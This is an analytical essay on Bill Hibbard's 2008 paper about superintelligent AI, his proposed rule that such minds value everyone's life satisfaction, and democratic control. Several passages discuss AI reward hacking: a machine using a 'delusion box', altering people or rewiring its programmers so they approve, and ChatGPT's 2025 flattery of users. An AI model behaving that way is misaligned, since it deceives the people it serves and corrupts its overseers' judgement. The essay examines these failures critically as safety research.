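# Bill Hibbard's "The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract": who should decide the values of superintelligent AI

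## The paper and its argument that superintelligence breaks the social contract

*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* is a ten-page paper by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It appeared in January 2008 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed electronic journal. Hibbard argues that minds far more intelligent than ours would destroy the assumptions that let people live together as equals. He concludes that society should permit such minds only if they value the long-term life satisfaction of everyone else, under rules the public settles through democratic politics.

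Hibbard uses "social contract" more loosely than most philosophers do, to mean the laws, morals and conventions that govern how people deal with one another. His "technology of mind" is the means to build machines more intelligent than humans and to raise the intelligence of human brains. He expects both within the twenty-first century. He argues that neuroscientists keep finding correlations between what brains do and what minds do, and that these would be absurd coincidences if brains did not explain minds. He concludes that if a physical organ can produce a mind, a machine eventually can too.

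Hibbard came to the subject from scientific computing. He worked at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center, where he was the principal author of Vis5D and VisAD, open-source programs that turn scientific data into interactive pictures. His first publication about intelligent machines, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), was a column for a computer graphics magazine, and it already contains much of the later argument. He noted that the highest IQ in history is about 200, only twice the average, while the largest computer of the day had perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. If human minds moved into machines, he argued, intelligence would vary as widely as computers do. He proposed that people might receive super-intelligence and indefinite life on condition that they learn to love everyone, and asked whether society would "make this bargain part of the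 social contract".

Hibbard's book *Super-Intelligent Machines* followed in 2002, with a chapter on public education and control. In a July 2005 essay, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, he made the social contract central. In May 2007 he gave a talk called *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, later the paper's title, at a conference in the United Nations building in New York. The conference's theme was the right of persons to "technological self-determination", according to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which co-sponsored it (IEET, 2007). Hibbard's slides were somewhat at odds with that theme, calling for "collective, democratic control over technology".

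In the 2008 paper, Hibbard asks for public education, a popular political movement and regulation. The paper does not use the word "transparency", though he later campaigned for transparent AI. He made the explicit case for opening AI designs to the public two months later, in a separate paper called "Open Source AI".

### A mind in four parts

The argument starts from a theory of what a mind is. Hibbard follows the computer scientist Eric Baum in treating brains as reinforcement learners. Such a system counts some things as good (food, successful offspring) and others as bad (pain), and it learns whatever behaviour increases the good and decreases the bad. On this account a mind has four parts:

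1. Reinforcement values, the things the mind works to increase or decrease. These are its basic motives.
2. Algorithms that learn behaviour from those values.
3. A simulation model of the world, which the mind learns from experience and uses to trace cause and effect.
4. A discount rate, which fixes how much a future reward counts against one available now.

The simulation model separates a brain from genetic evolution. Evolution also "learns", in that genes which make more copies of themselves spread, but only by blind trial and error. A person whose idea fails can reason back to the likely cause. Hibbard's 2005 essay gives the example of chess, where a player's plan is also an account of cause and effect, so after a loss the player can identify the move responsible.

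Hibbard gives no formula for the discount rate, but in the usual one, a reward *r* that lies *t* steps ahead counts as γ<sup>t</sup> × *r*, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight. With γ at 0.99, it keeps about 90 per cent. Two minds with the same values and knowledge can therefore behave quite differently if their discount rates differ, since one may take a small reward now while the other waits for a larger one.

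Hibbard divides the mind this way to separate values from learning and from the model of the world. The same learning algorithms and world model could serve company profits, military victory or human welfare. Humans have to live with the values evolution gave them, but designers will choose the values of machines. Hibbard can therefore discuss what values an intelligent machine should have while admitting that nobody yet knows how to build the learning algorithms and models that intelligence requires.

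Even on Hibbard's own account, intelligence and values are not quite separate. A mind has to learn its simulation model, and the value that drives this learning is accurate prediction. Any mind intelligent enough to matter therefore has at least one motive that comes with its intelligence. Hibbard recognizes that such a mind might take resources away from people to predict better, and he tries to address this danger in the rule he proposes for the other values.

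Hibbard also needs a measure of machine intelligence, since an IQ of a million would be meaningless. He uses the number of people a mind can know well. For humans he puts this at about 200, a capacity that evolved because working in groups was beneficial. In 2008 he observed that Google's servers already kept the search histories of hundreds of millions of users. Once those servers could converse, the histories would grow into detailed models of the users' minds, and large servers would eventually know billions of people well. Such a mind would know how almost every individual was likely to behave, whereas economists and campaign managers work from population statistics.

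This is an odd measure of intelligence because it depends on access to data as much as on cleverness. A brilliant machine sealed in a laboratory would score zero. But Hibbard offers it as a measure "relevant to power in the human world", and it suits that purpose well because his argument is about who can predict and steer whom.

### Three assumptions and what follows from losing them

Hibbard claims that the social contract rests on three assumptions that people rarely question. The first is that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which people rely on when they say that a competitive economy offers equal opportunity. The second is that humans share roughly the same motives, which lawmakers take for granted when they write tax codes and other laws. The third is that lives are limited and of roughly equal length, so a state can promise pensions until death and count on inheritance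 taxes to stop family fortunes from growing forever. The 2005 essay included only the first two assumptions; Hibbard had added the third by the 2007 talk.

Hibbard defends the claim about equal intelligence by pointing out that computers had matched the chess skill that sets Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but were still far from matching the skills of language and movement that he shares with everyone. By this standard, the abilities people share are much larger than the differences between them. Machines have since become fluent in language, but this happened about twenty-five years after one beat Kasparov, and the argument depends only on language being harder for machines than chess.

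Hibbard argues that technology will end all three conditions. Some people will buy more intelligent brains, designers will give minds any motives they choose, and life spans will become indefinite. He then describes several ways these changes could lead to unequal rights and rule by a few.

One argument concerns conversation. Young children cannot follow adult talk, so adults leave them out of important decisions. The gap between ordinary people and superintelligent minds would be much wider. Two such minds might discuss the economy in terms that no ordinary human could follow, and if they had motives like ours, they would shut everyone else out. In a 2011 abstract, *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Hibbard added that an English speaker can learn French, but the most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn. The exclusion he describes also depends on the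 motives of the more intelligent party, as he acknowledges by making it conditional on motives like ours. Most people cannot fully follow their doctor's reasoning but are still well served, because the doctor can explain the choice and usually means them well.

Wealth could also break the social contract. Some people already own nearly a million times as much as the average person. If wealth buys a proportionately more intelligent brain, and that brain earns more wealth, the gap keeps growing. When a rich person and an average one both earn 3 per cent a year, the ratio between their fortunes stays the same. If the better brain raises the rich person's return to 5 per cent, the ratio doubles about every 36 years. Death and inheritance tax now interrupt this process, but an owner who lived indefinitely would avoid both. Hibbard concludes that such people would eventually more or less own and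 rule the world.

The argument is weakest in the step from money to intelligence. Rich people can buy more computing power, but the loop continues only if each extra purchase keeps giving them an advantage over everyone else. If returns diminished, or if nearly everyone could hire a mind almost as good, the gap might stop widening. Private wealth is also not the only way to concentrate power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes "AI-enabled autocracies" among the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring.

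Humans mix self-interest with compassion, but a company might build a mind that values only profit, and a government might build one that values only political or military power. Hibbard draws a comparison with multinational mining companies whose operations have poisoned indigenous people near the mines. Stockholders tolerate such conduct at a distance, though it would horrify them in their own lives. The owners of a super-intelligent agent might be just as detached from what it does. Existing law punishes people who act without compassion, but it was not written for a mind that is both super-intelligent and wholly without compassion.

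This case is stronger than the others because it requires only that an organisation put its own narrow purpose into a very capable machine, not that humans diverge in intelligence or that anyone live for ever.

### Whether equal rights rest on equal ability

Thomas Jefferson argued in February 1809 that rights do not depend on intelligence. He was writing to Henri Grégoire, a French champion of racial equality who had sent him a book on the literature of Black writers. Jefferson had earlier published doubts about Black people's intellectual gifts. He told Grégoire that he hoped to see those doubts refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights." The *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire* gives the example of Isaac Newton, who surpassed others in understanding but was not for that reason lord of their person or property.

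Philosophers have stated the same idea more precisely. On Agar's (2012) account, Allen Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Everyone who crosses it has full moral status, and no higher status exists, so an enhanced person would gain powers but no extra moral weight. Agar disagrees, arguing that "post-persons", with a higher moral status than mere persons, are possible and that it would be bad to create them. Defenders of the threshold view already rank persons above animals because of what persons can do, so they need a reason to reject a second threshold above personhood.

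But if Jefferson and Buchanan are right, Hibbard's premise fails as a claim about what *justifies* equal rights. It can still hold as a claim about what has *kept them in place*, which is closer to what he wrote in 2005, when he said that the historical trend toward equality "grows out of" roughly equal intelligence and human social feelings. Jefferson's own life illustrates this. He wrote his sentence about rights while holding people in slavery, and the principle, though sound, did nothing for them as long as others had the power to ignore it.

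Hibbard takes the idea of the social contract from Thomas Hobbes, whose argument supports this causal reading fairly well. In *The Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in a war of all against all, which they escape by agreeing to set up a sovereign who can enforce the peace. He starts from the premise that people are equal, which *Equality and Unsociability* (2023) describes as a matter of roughly equal powers, not dignity. Physically, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others. Hobbes also thought people were equal in mind, because prudence is only experience, and everyone gains an equal share of it in equal time.

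Neither of Hobbes's grounds for human equality would hold for a super-intelligent machine. A machine that ran on many servers would be hard to kill, and one that knew billions of people well might notice a conspiracy forming before the conspirators did. It would also have more time than any person to gain experience, since it could converse with millions of people at once and need never die. Hobbes's argument thus links two of Hibbard's three assumptions, intelligence and life span, more closely than Hibbard does.

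In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes rejects Aristotle's idea that wiser people are fit by nature to command. Even if nature has made people unequal, he says, "such equality must be admitted", because people who think themselves equal will not make peace except on equal terms. This is compatible with Hibbard's argument. Hobbes's contract does not require people to be equal in fact, but he concedes equality to win their consent, which is necessary only if their refusal would do harm. A mind with nothing to fear from human resistance has no such reason to concede anything.

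Hibbard wants to preserve equality as an ideal, which requires a moral argument that Hobbes does not supply. For Hobbes, a commonwealth is still a true one when a conqueror spares the defeated on condition that they obey, so an overwhelmingly stronger mind could rule everyone else without breaking any contract. The 2005 essay had two candidates for the missing argument. R. M. Hare held that anyone who uses words like "right" and "ought" must apply them in the same way to everyone, and John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. In the 2008 paper, Hibbard drops both and cites instead the long, uneven historical progress toward equality. That trend offers little protection against superintelligence, which on Hibbard's own account removes the trend's cause.

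Hibbard's legal evidence has a different flaw. He lists five ways the law already treats people or animals differently according to mental ability. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that executing people with an intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. Many jurisdictions do not hold people responsible if a mental defect kept them from understanding that what they did was wrong. Many countries have a separate legal system for children, and animals have a very different status from humans. In the early twentieth century, the United States and other countries forcibly sterilised people they classed as mentally deficient. Hibbard infers from these precedents that a wide range of intelligence "will certainly lead to different legal rights and responsibilities".

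The examples are mixed, since *Atkins* and the insanity defence protect people, compulsory sterilisation was an abuse, and the law for children combines protection with exclusion. More importantly, they all concern people who fall below the level of understanding that ordinary adults have. Above that level, the law does not distinguish by intelligence, so a Nobel laureate and a slow learner each have one vote and answer to the same courts. The examples therefore show only a minimum threshold, while Hibbard's argument needs legal treatment to vary with intelligence above it too.

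It is harder to say whether this floor of competence could move. Daniel Wikler, a philosopher cited in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, argued that a cognitively enhanced majority would be justified in restricting everyone else's liberties for their own good, as the majority now does with people it deems incompetent. A liberal can answer that competence means being able to run one's own life, which ordinary adults could still do however clever their neighbours became. That answer works better against paternalism than against political exclusion, as Douglas (2015) shows in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*. Adults are usually thought to have the right to set up institutions too complex for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. Super-enhanced beings might claim the same right against us and build a political order too complex for ordinary people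 to take part in effectively. Ordinary adults could then lose their say in government without any change in their abilities or moral status, because others had made governing more difficult. Douglas presents such exclusion as one possible harm of enhancement and does not think such harms obviously outweigh the benefits.

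## The proposed rule: greater intelligence only for minds that value everyone's life satisfaction

Hibbard frames his rule as a bargain in which a mind that gets much more than normal human intelligence must value "the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds." The rule covers enhanced people as well as machines, so anyone who moved into a superior artificial brain would have to accept new motives too. In the 2005 essay, Hibbard argued that such a person would still be the same person at first, because values shape what a mind learns next. They would start with all their old habits and gradually unlearn the selfish and xenophobic ones.

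### Motives instead of laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics (1942) require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. Hibbard treats the laws as the first attempt to adapt the social contract to intelligent machines. He thinks they fail because laws are always ambiguous, which is why human societies need judges to apply theirs. In the 2001 column, he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" and compared Asimov's approach to expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which had not produced intelligence. The 2008 paper adds a remark by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one.

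Hibbard would therefore build the protection into the mind's reinforcement values, the first of the four parts in his model of mind. A mind that wants people to do well has no reason to look for loopholes in a rule that protects them.

This answers only part of Kurzweil's point that "no purely technical strategy" would work. A mind would not try to escape its own motives, but it would pursue them as its designers built them, which may not be what the designers meant. The phrase "life satisfaction" is ambiguous, as Hibbard found Asimov's laws to be, and somebody has to define it in a form a machine can learn. Most of the rule's detailed provisions are attempts to do that.

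### The provisions

Hibbard rejects any formula for well-being and instead measures it by each person's own expressions of satisfaction, because he thinks this best respects human freedom. He wants long-term satisfaction to count rather than brief euphoria, so he gives the mind a discount rate that strongly favours the distant future. The mind would then gain little by providing pleasures that people later regret. But the discount rate does not determine what counts as satisfaction, so a lifetime of drug-induced bliss would still score very well unless the mind also had the right idea of satisfaction.

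The mind must learn from people how to classify humans, other minds and their emotions. Its classifications must match the general human consensus, which therefore determines who counts as well as what they feel. The mind must keep relearning because technology will change what people are and how they show their feelings.

Hibbard wrote of "all humans" in the 2001 column and the 2005 essay, but of "all other intelligent minds" in the 2008 paper. He does not explain the change, but he expected the line between humans and machines to blur, and a rule for humans alone might have left out people who had moved into artificial brains. The wider wording creates a counting problem, since someone could copy a contented digital mind a billion times and outweigh everyone else's scores. In an email, Hibbard (2006) suggested averaging happiness, so that numbers alone would not raise the result. Averaging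 does not solve this case, because adding minds that are happier than average raises the average too.

Another provision limits computing power, so that a mind does not take resources from people to improve its predictions. Hibbard would let a mind add computing power only when its model of the world shows that better predictions would bring a net increase in the happiness of others. The mind would apply this test to itself, using the same model it wants to improve. Because the test requires only a net increase, it would allow some people to become less happy if others gained more.

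The last two provisions concern the unhappy. Unhappiness counts for more than happiness, so that the mind works hardest for those who need it most, as parents do with their children. The dead also continue to count, at the lowest possible score, because a mind that values happiness might otherwise let incurably miserable people die.

In 2005 Hibbard followed Rawls and asked machines to maximise the happiness of the least happy. The 2008 paper only gives unhappiness extra weight. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015, first released in 2014) gives two objections to the stricter version. Even the most progressive societies do not help only their worst-off members, and strict priority conflicts with the provision about death. Once one person has died, the lowest score stays at the bottom of the scale for good, whatever the machine does for the living. The 2005 essay contained both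 strict priority and the death provision, so a machine built to follow it would have had no reason to help anyone after the first death.

### A worked example

Suppose, in an example that is not Hibbard's, that life satisfaction runs from −10 to 10, that A, B and C start at −8, 2 and 6, and that the mind triples every negative score before adding the scores.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Plain sum | Sum with negatives tripled |
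|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | −8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | −12 |
| Policy 2 | −5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −7 |
| A dies and drops out | none | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| A dies and counts as −10 | −10 | 2 | 6 | −2 | −22 |

Policy 1 has the higher plain sum, although it does nothing for A. Policy 2, which helps only A, scores higher once the negative scores are tripled. If the dead aren't counted, A's death scores higher than either policy, with a total of 8. If A is still counted after death, at −10, that outcome becomes the worst, with a total of −22. Both provisions do what Hibbard wanted in this case.

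They leave two gaps. First, the death rule protects people in proportion to how far they are from the bottom of the scale. C's death would count for 36 points, but the death of someone at −9 would count for only 3, and someone already at −10 has no protection. If caring for that person used resources that could make B slightly happier, the mind would do better by letting the person die. Yet Hibbard wrote the rule for the inconsolably unhappy. Second, the rule makes no exception for a person who wants to die, although the 2005 essay named euthanasia as a matter for political debate.

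Hibbard also says that weighting unhappiness "will avoid the tyranny of the majority", but no finite weight can guarantee this. If one person falls from 0 to −5, the loss counts as 15 after tripling, and sixteen contented people who gain one point each outweigh it. Hibbard copied the sentence unchanged from the 2005 essay, where it described an earlier, Rawlsian version of the principle. It was closer to the truth there, because no majority, however large, could have justified making its victim the least happy person of all.

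### The dispute over smiling faces

Much of the criticism of Hibbard's rule targets an earlier design. In the 2001 column he proposed building fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate emotional values. By 2004 he had replaced this with two learning processes that never stop. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, using agreement from the people it currently recognises as reinforcement. The second learns behaviour, using the happiness that the first detects as reinforcement.

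Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Hibbard's reinforcement design "invariably fatal" in 2003. Hibbard (2003) replied that banning reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence." In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk in which he quoted the 2001 column. He asked whether a superintelligence with such hard-wired values would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", since these might count as smiles under what it had learned.

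Hibbard replied on 5 June that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. He also asked Yudkowsky to criticise his newer work. In his public *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

The next day, Yudkowsky (2006) answered, "The AI *is* the code." He meant that a machine does not receive its code as instructions that it can hand back if the results look wrong. Early on, the machine could not make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody would have taught it that they do not count. Once it could make them, its teachers would object too late. On 12 June Yudkowsky added that discriminating between two things differs from classifying them. Any machine can discriminate between a smiling person and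 a smiley-face, because the two images differ. Whether it puts them in the same class depends on how it generalises from its examples, and more intelligence does not make it generalise as its designers hoped.

Hibbard's answer on 15 June was better than his first because it named the motive that would direct a mind's intelligence, rather than relying on intelligence alone. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would classify things as people do if agreement with people reinforced its classifications.

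The best-known reply is Yudkowsky's 2008 *Magical Categories*. It illustrates the problem with a story that Yudkowsky warned might not be true. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passes their tests, even on photographs left out of its training. It then fails for the army, because the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky argued that what counts as a "smile" depends on everything people value, so examples from ordinary life cannot settle cases that nobody has imagined. A machine could therefore know the difference between a smiley-face and a happy person without caring about it, a point that also came up in the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*.

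In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky still mainly criticized the 2001 column. Hibbard had objected to this focus two years earlier, writing that he repudiated "supervised learning of hard-wired values". Yudkowsky kept the quotation from the column because he thought no passage in the 2004 paper introduced the idea as clearly, and because he saw no important difference between the two designs, but he offered to add a footnote. At the end of the essay he turned to the 2004 version, predicting that a machine rewarded by human agreement would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

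The relearning provision in the 2008 paper does deal with the smiley-face itself. In the 2001 design, the problem arose because training ended before the machine met any such object. A machine that kept checking its classifications against human opinion, and did so before acting, would find that nobody regards a molecular smiley-face as a happy person. But the provision doesn't answer the wider objection, because the machine is now rewarded for human agreement. It can get that agreement by learning what people think or by changing what they think, and the 2008 rule does not distinguish between them.

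Robin Lee Powell, another participant in the 2006 discussion, came closest to this point, arguing that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's conditions by keeping people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard replied that life satisfaction takes activity, love and meaningful work, so nobody would recognise such people as satisfied with their lives, and neither would the machine. That is a fair answer to permanent ecstasy, but it is less convincing against a subtler alteration that left people active and affectionate while making them much easier to satisfy.

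Richard Loosemore later sided with Hibbard in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He proposed "checking code" that compares a machine's plans with what its programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had already considered this idea and objected that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would not check before rewiring them. He also argued that a truly intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and would take its makers' horror as evidence that it had.

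The first argument is stronger, because a check on every action also covers rewiring. But it defends Hibbard's design by adding a rule that overrides the machine's motives, and Hibbard chose motives because he did not trust rules. The second argument works only if the machine is trying to do what its makers meant. A machine trying to maximise a score would learn from their horror only that they dislike the result.

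### Hibbard's correction

In September 2012 Hibbard conceded the central point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He quoted the rule from the 2008 paper and wrote that an AI following it would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. His admission therefore covers the 2008 rule as well as the 2001 column named in the title. He credited the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem and called the smiley-face argument "moot".

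Hibbard had already been working on a related fault. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets a machine alter its own observations. Suppose the machine assigns probability *P* to the box existing, and can earn an average reward of *r*, below 1, without using it. Because the box delivers the maximum reward of 1, using it is worth at least *P*, while declining is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). If *r* is 0.8 and *P* is 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9 and declining at most 0.82, so the machine chooses the box.

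In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011, published in a journal in 2012), Hibbard's remedy is to calculate reward from the machine's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one of his examples, the machine scores a point whenever it correctly matches a hidden variable that changes partly at random. If it falsifies its own observations, it loses track of the variable and scores less, so it keeps observing. Hibbard named the 2008 provision on constantly relearning human emotions as a forerunner of this method. He gave examples but no general proof, and the argument works only in a world with some randomness, because a machine that could predict everything would not need to keep observing. The method also doesn't correct the 2008 error, because if a machine had altered people to be easily pleased, an accurate model of them would show that they were pleased.

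Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, took on that error directly in December 2012. He proposed a system with two stages. The first only watches people and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person's values, and takes no action of its own. The second acts, and it scores a possible future as

U = [f(u<sub>1</sub>) + f(u<sub>2</sub>) + … + f(u<sub>N</sub>)] / N

Here u<sub>1</sub> is the score, between 0 and 1, that the first person *as they are now* would give that future, and so on for all N people alive today. Nobody could ask real people about every possible future, so the machine presents each one as an interactive simulation to its models of those people, which explore and rate it. The function f rises more slowly as scores increase, so an improvement for a dissatisfied person counts for more than the same improvement for a contented one.

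The important change is who judges the outcome. Under the 2008 rule, people whom the machine had altered could report that they were satisfied, and that would count in its favour. Under the new rule, people as they are today judge their altered future selves, and most would presumably be appalled. Because the list of people is fixed, the machine also gets no reward for creating new people who are easy to please.

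Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, reported that the paper won a prize for AI safety research from the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky was at the same institute when he attacked the earlier design.

Hibbard did not claim to have solved the problem. He could not prove that the second stage avoids all unintended behaviour, and he acknowledged that imagining a future is not the same as living in it. Human values also change. In the 2014 book he decided that the machine must keep updating its picture of them, because people would not want their world run on the prejudices of past centuries. Updating brings back some of the earlier danger, since the machine will have influenced the values it later learns. The design also still does not guarantee protection for minorities. Hibbard wrote in the book that their protection depends on the choice of f, and he acknowledged that trusting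 humanity's collective judgement is risky. Discussing the design alongside Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Hibbard (2019) called the extra weight for dissatisfied people "a hack", though he saw no good theoretical alternative.

Nobody has built Hibbard's two-stage machine, but companies do train chatbots on learned measures of human approval, and one failure of this training is closely relevant to his rule. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update within days because the chatbot had started to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Its tests before release had looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too heavily on short-term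 feedback. Hibbard had ruled out such rewards in 2005, but they are easier to use because developers can collect ratings at the end of a conversation, without waiting to measure people's long-term life satisfaction before training the next model.

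## Democratic control: how the public is supposed to decide

A rule about what super-intelligent minds must value has no effect unless someone can enforce it on the companies and governments that build them. Hibbard wants the public to do this through ordinary democratic politics.

### Between a ban and total freedom

Hibbard thinks a ban would fail because people want the technology's benefits too much. They already exercise, pay for medical care, read and save for retirement, and he thinks they would want longer lives, better minds and less work for the same reasons. In the 2005 essay he also argued that a ban would become harder to enforce, because as technology in general advances, an organisation can more easily build a dangerous machine without any government noticing. He expected regulated super-intelligent machines to be good at finding such outlaws.

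Hibbard rejects complete freedom just as firmly. Nobody would let private citizens experiment with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and he calls the technologies of mind and life "ultimately much more dangerous than such weapons." He doesn't defend this ranking in the 2008 paper. The closest he comes is in the 2005 essay, where he claims that intelligence is the ultimate source of power because humans use it to rule other species and invent weapons.

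The remaining option is regulated development, which requires legislation. Hibbard was reassured that the most technically advanced countries were democracies, and he thought democracy works best on issues the public understands and cares about. On other issues, he wrote in 2005, lobbyists usually get their way. So the first job is to educate the public and build a movement like those for the environment, consumer safety and arms control.

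The case against a ban also counts against regulation, because a laboratory that can evade a ban can also hide from inspectors. But regulation lets law-abiding developers continue their work, and they might stay ahead of those who break the law. In 2005 Hibbard wanted public research money to keep them ahead and international treaties to spread the rules. The 2008 paper is weaker because it leaves out both.

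The premise about democracies is weaker now than when Hibbard wrote. China is now one of the leading developers of AI, and a movement of informed voters has no obvious way to influence policy there. The undated *Abstract for "The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence"*, which proposes much the same bargain as Hibbard's paper, concedes that enforcement will be difficult among sovereign nations. It adds that raising people's mental abilities will probably be much easier than changing their values. If so, customers could buy greater mental abilities well before anyone could supply the motives that the bargain requires.

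Hibbard's middle course put him at odds with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 had called for society to give up genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots, and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who in 2002 had warned against altering human nature. Hibbard answered Joy in the 2005 essay and Fukuyama in the 2008 paper, arguing in both that the benefits made the technology too attractive to stop. He agreed with Fukuyama that transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technical means, is dangerous, "like most significant ideas". But his answer doesn't meet Fukuyama's moral objection, because changing human nature could be wrong even if no one can stop it.

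The other camp, libertarian transhumanists, was on Hibbard's side of that dispute but saw any regulation of biotechnology or superintelligence as a violation of their rights. Hibbard replied that nearly everyone accepts rules for dangerous machines such as artillery. He opposed a ban partly for tactical reasons, because he feared that attempting one would provoke a backlash ending in no rules at all.

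Hibbard's closest ally was James Hughes, whose 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* he cites for the middle path. In an essay for the IEET, Hughes proposed a "general social wage" paid out of what robots produce. He also argued that machine minds able to understand and obey the obligations of a democracy should have the right to own property and vote. Hibbard never went that far, and in 2005 he thought machines would need only the fulfilment of serving people well. The disagreement has practical consequences because software is easy to copy, and if every copy of a machine mind had a vote, whoever owned the most servers could win elections.

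### Pensions and weapons

Hibbard needed issues that could interest voters before superintelligence arrived. One was Social Security, the US public pension system, because its trustees already have to project the economy 75 years ahead. In the projections Hibbard used, productivity growth fell from an average of 2.9 per cent a year to 1.7 per cent by 2013 and stayed there until 2080. On that assumption the trust fund would run out by 2042, and one proposed remedy was to raise the retirement age.

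Over 75 years, output per hour multiplies by about 3.5 at 1.7 per cent annual growth and by about 8.5 at 2.9 per cent. Hibbard expected much faster growth than either, because he thought machines would probably out-compete people for every job within that period. He took up a suggestion by the roboticist Hans Moravec that governments gradually lower the retirement age until it reaches zero. Everyone would then live on a pension financed by what machines produce.

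Hibbard opposed splitting Social Security into private accounts. Such accounts stop one person's contributions from paying for another's benefits, and a population without jobs would need that kind of transfer. He noted that faster productivity growth would postpone the fund's exhaustion, "possibly forever". But this holds only while people earn wages, because a tax on wages supplies most of the system's money. If machines did all the work, the fund could run out even as output rose sharply. Congress would have to tax the machines' owners instead, which would be much harder politically than adjusting a retirement age.

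Hibbard also wanted the wealth shared "on an international scale". He didn't explain why voters in the country that owned the machines would agree to this.

Hibbard's other test case was intelligent weapons. The US Army's Future Combat Systems project, a plan to automate and network the battlefield, was expected to cost $127 billion, and the Department of Defense was the largest funder of AI research. The immediate question was whether machines should make life-and-death decisions in battle. Hibbard warned that in the longer term such weapons would let a small group rule "without the need for the cooperation of citizen soldiers." He wanted a ban on weapons more intelligent than humans, with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as precedents.

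This is in tension with his view that nobody can ban the technology of mind. He could answer that the public wants longer lives and less work but doesn't want robot armies. But governments do want them, and a mind that can run an economy could probably run a war too, so inspectors would struggle to tell permitted machines from forbidden ones.

The two cases strengthen his argument more together than either does alone. Ordinary people have some power over their rulers because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. Automation would weaken the workers' power, and intelligent weapons would weaken the soldiers'. If the public waited until both powers were gone, it would have only its legal rights to rely on, so Hibbard's movement has to win while rulers still need workers and soldiers. In 2005 he worried that there might not be enough time.

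### If the voters choose something else

Hibbard writes that any change to the social contract "will have to be worked out in a political process." He also says the result should be his own rule about life satisfaction. He doesn't discuss what should happen if the process produces a different result.

Democratic control could easily conflict with Hibbard's rule. Suppose that, in a fair and informed vote, a majority in one country chooses a super-intelligent machine that values only the satisfaction of that country's citizens. Hibbard's rule forbids the machine because it ignores every other intelligent mind, but his commitment to democratic control seems to permit it.

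Hibbard's rule could be read as a proposal that the public is free to reject, just as an environmentalist can argue for a particular clean-air law and still accept that parliament decides. This reading fits the 2005 essay, where he said that politics must ultimately settle machine values and gave the distribution of wealth as an example. Voters could reject his rule, however. They can repeal a bad clean-air law after the next election, but they might not be able to change the values of a mind more powerful than their government.

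The alternative is to treat the rule as a constitutional limit that no ordinary majority may override. That would protect foreigners and minorities, but it needs a court or other body to enforce it, and Hibbard doesn't name one or explain where its authority would come from. He also doesn't name an agency to license super-intelligent minds or inspect their values, or propose a voting procedure for choosing those values.

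In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard observed that some groups wish for the extinction or subjugation of others. He wrote that filtering such wishes out of a machine's values might require "semantic surgery", meaning editing the values given to the machine, not the people who hold them. This suggests that he leaned towards limiting which of the public's wishes a machine should follow. The precaution is sensible, but whoever does the editing decides which wishes count, and he did not say who that should be.

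Another question is why the public should decide at all if better-informed minds are available. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, traces the liberal case for freedom to John Stuart Mill, who held that people given liberty generally know how to pursue their own interests better than anyone else does. A mind that knew billions of people well would make that claim harder to defend. Hibbard keeps Mill's principle for ends, since each person remains the judge of their own satisfaction, but he has no comparable argument about means. The machine might well know better than a voter which policy would satisfy that voter.

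### The dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser

Between April and July 2012, Hibbard discussed these problems in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. They agreed that machines with general intelligence were likely this century and could be disastrous or wonderful, but disagreed about which danger deserved more attention.

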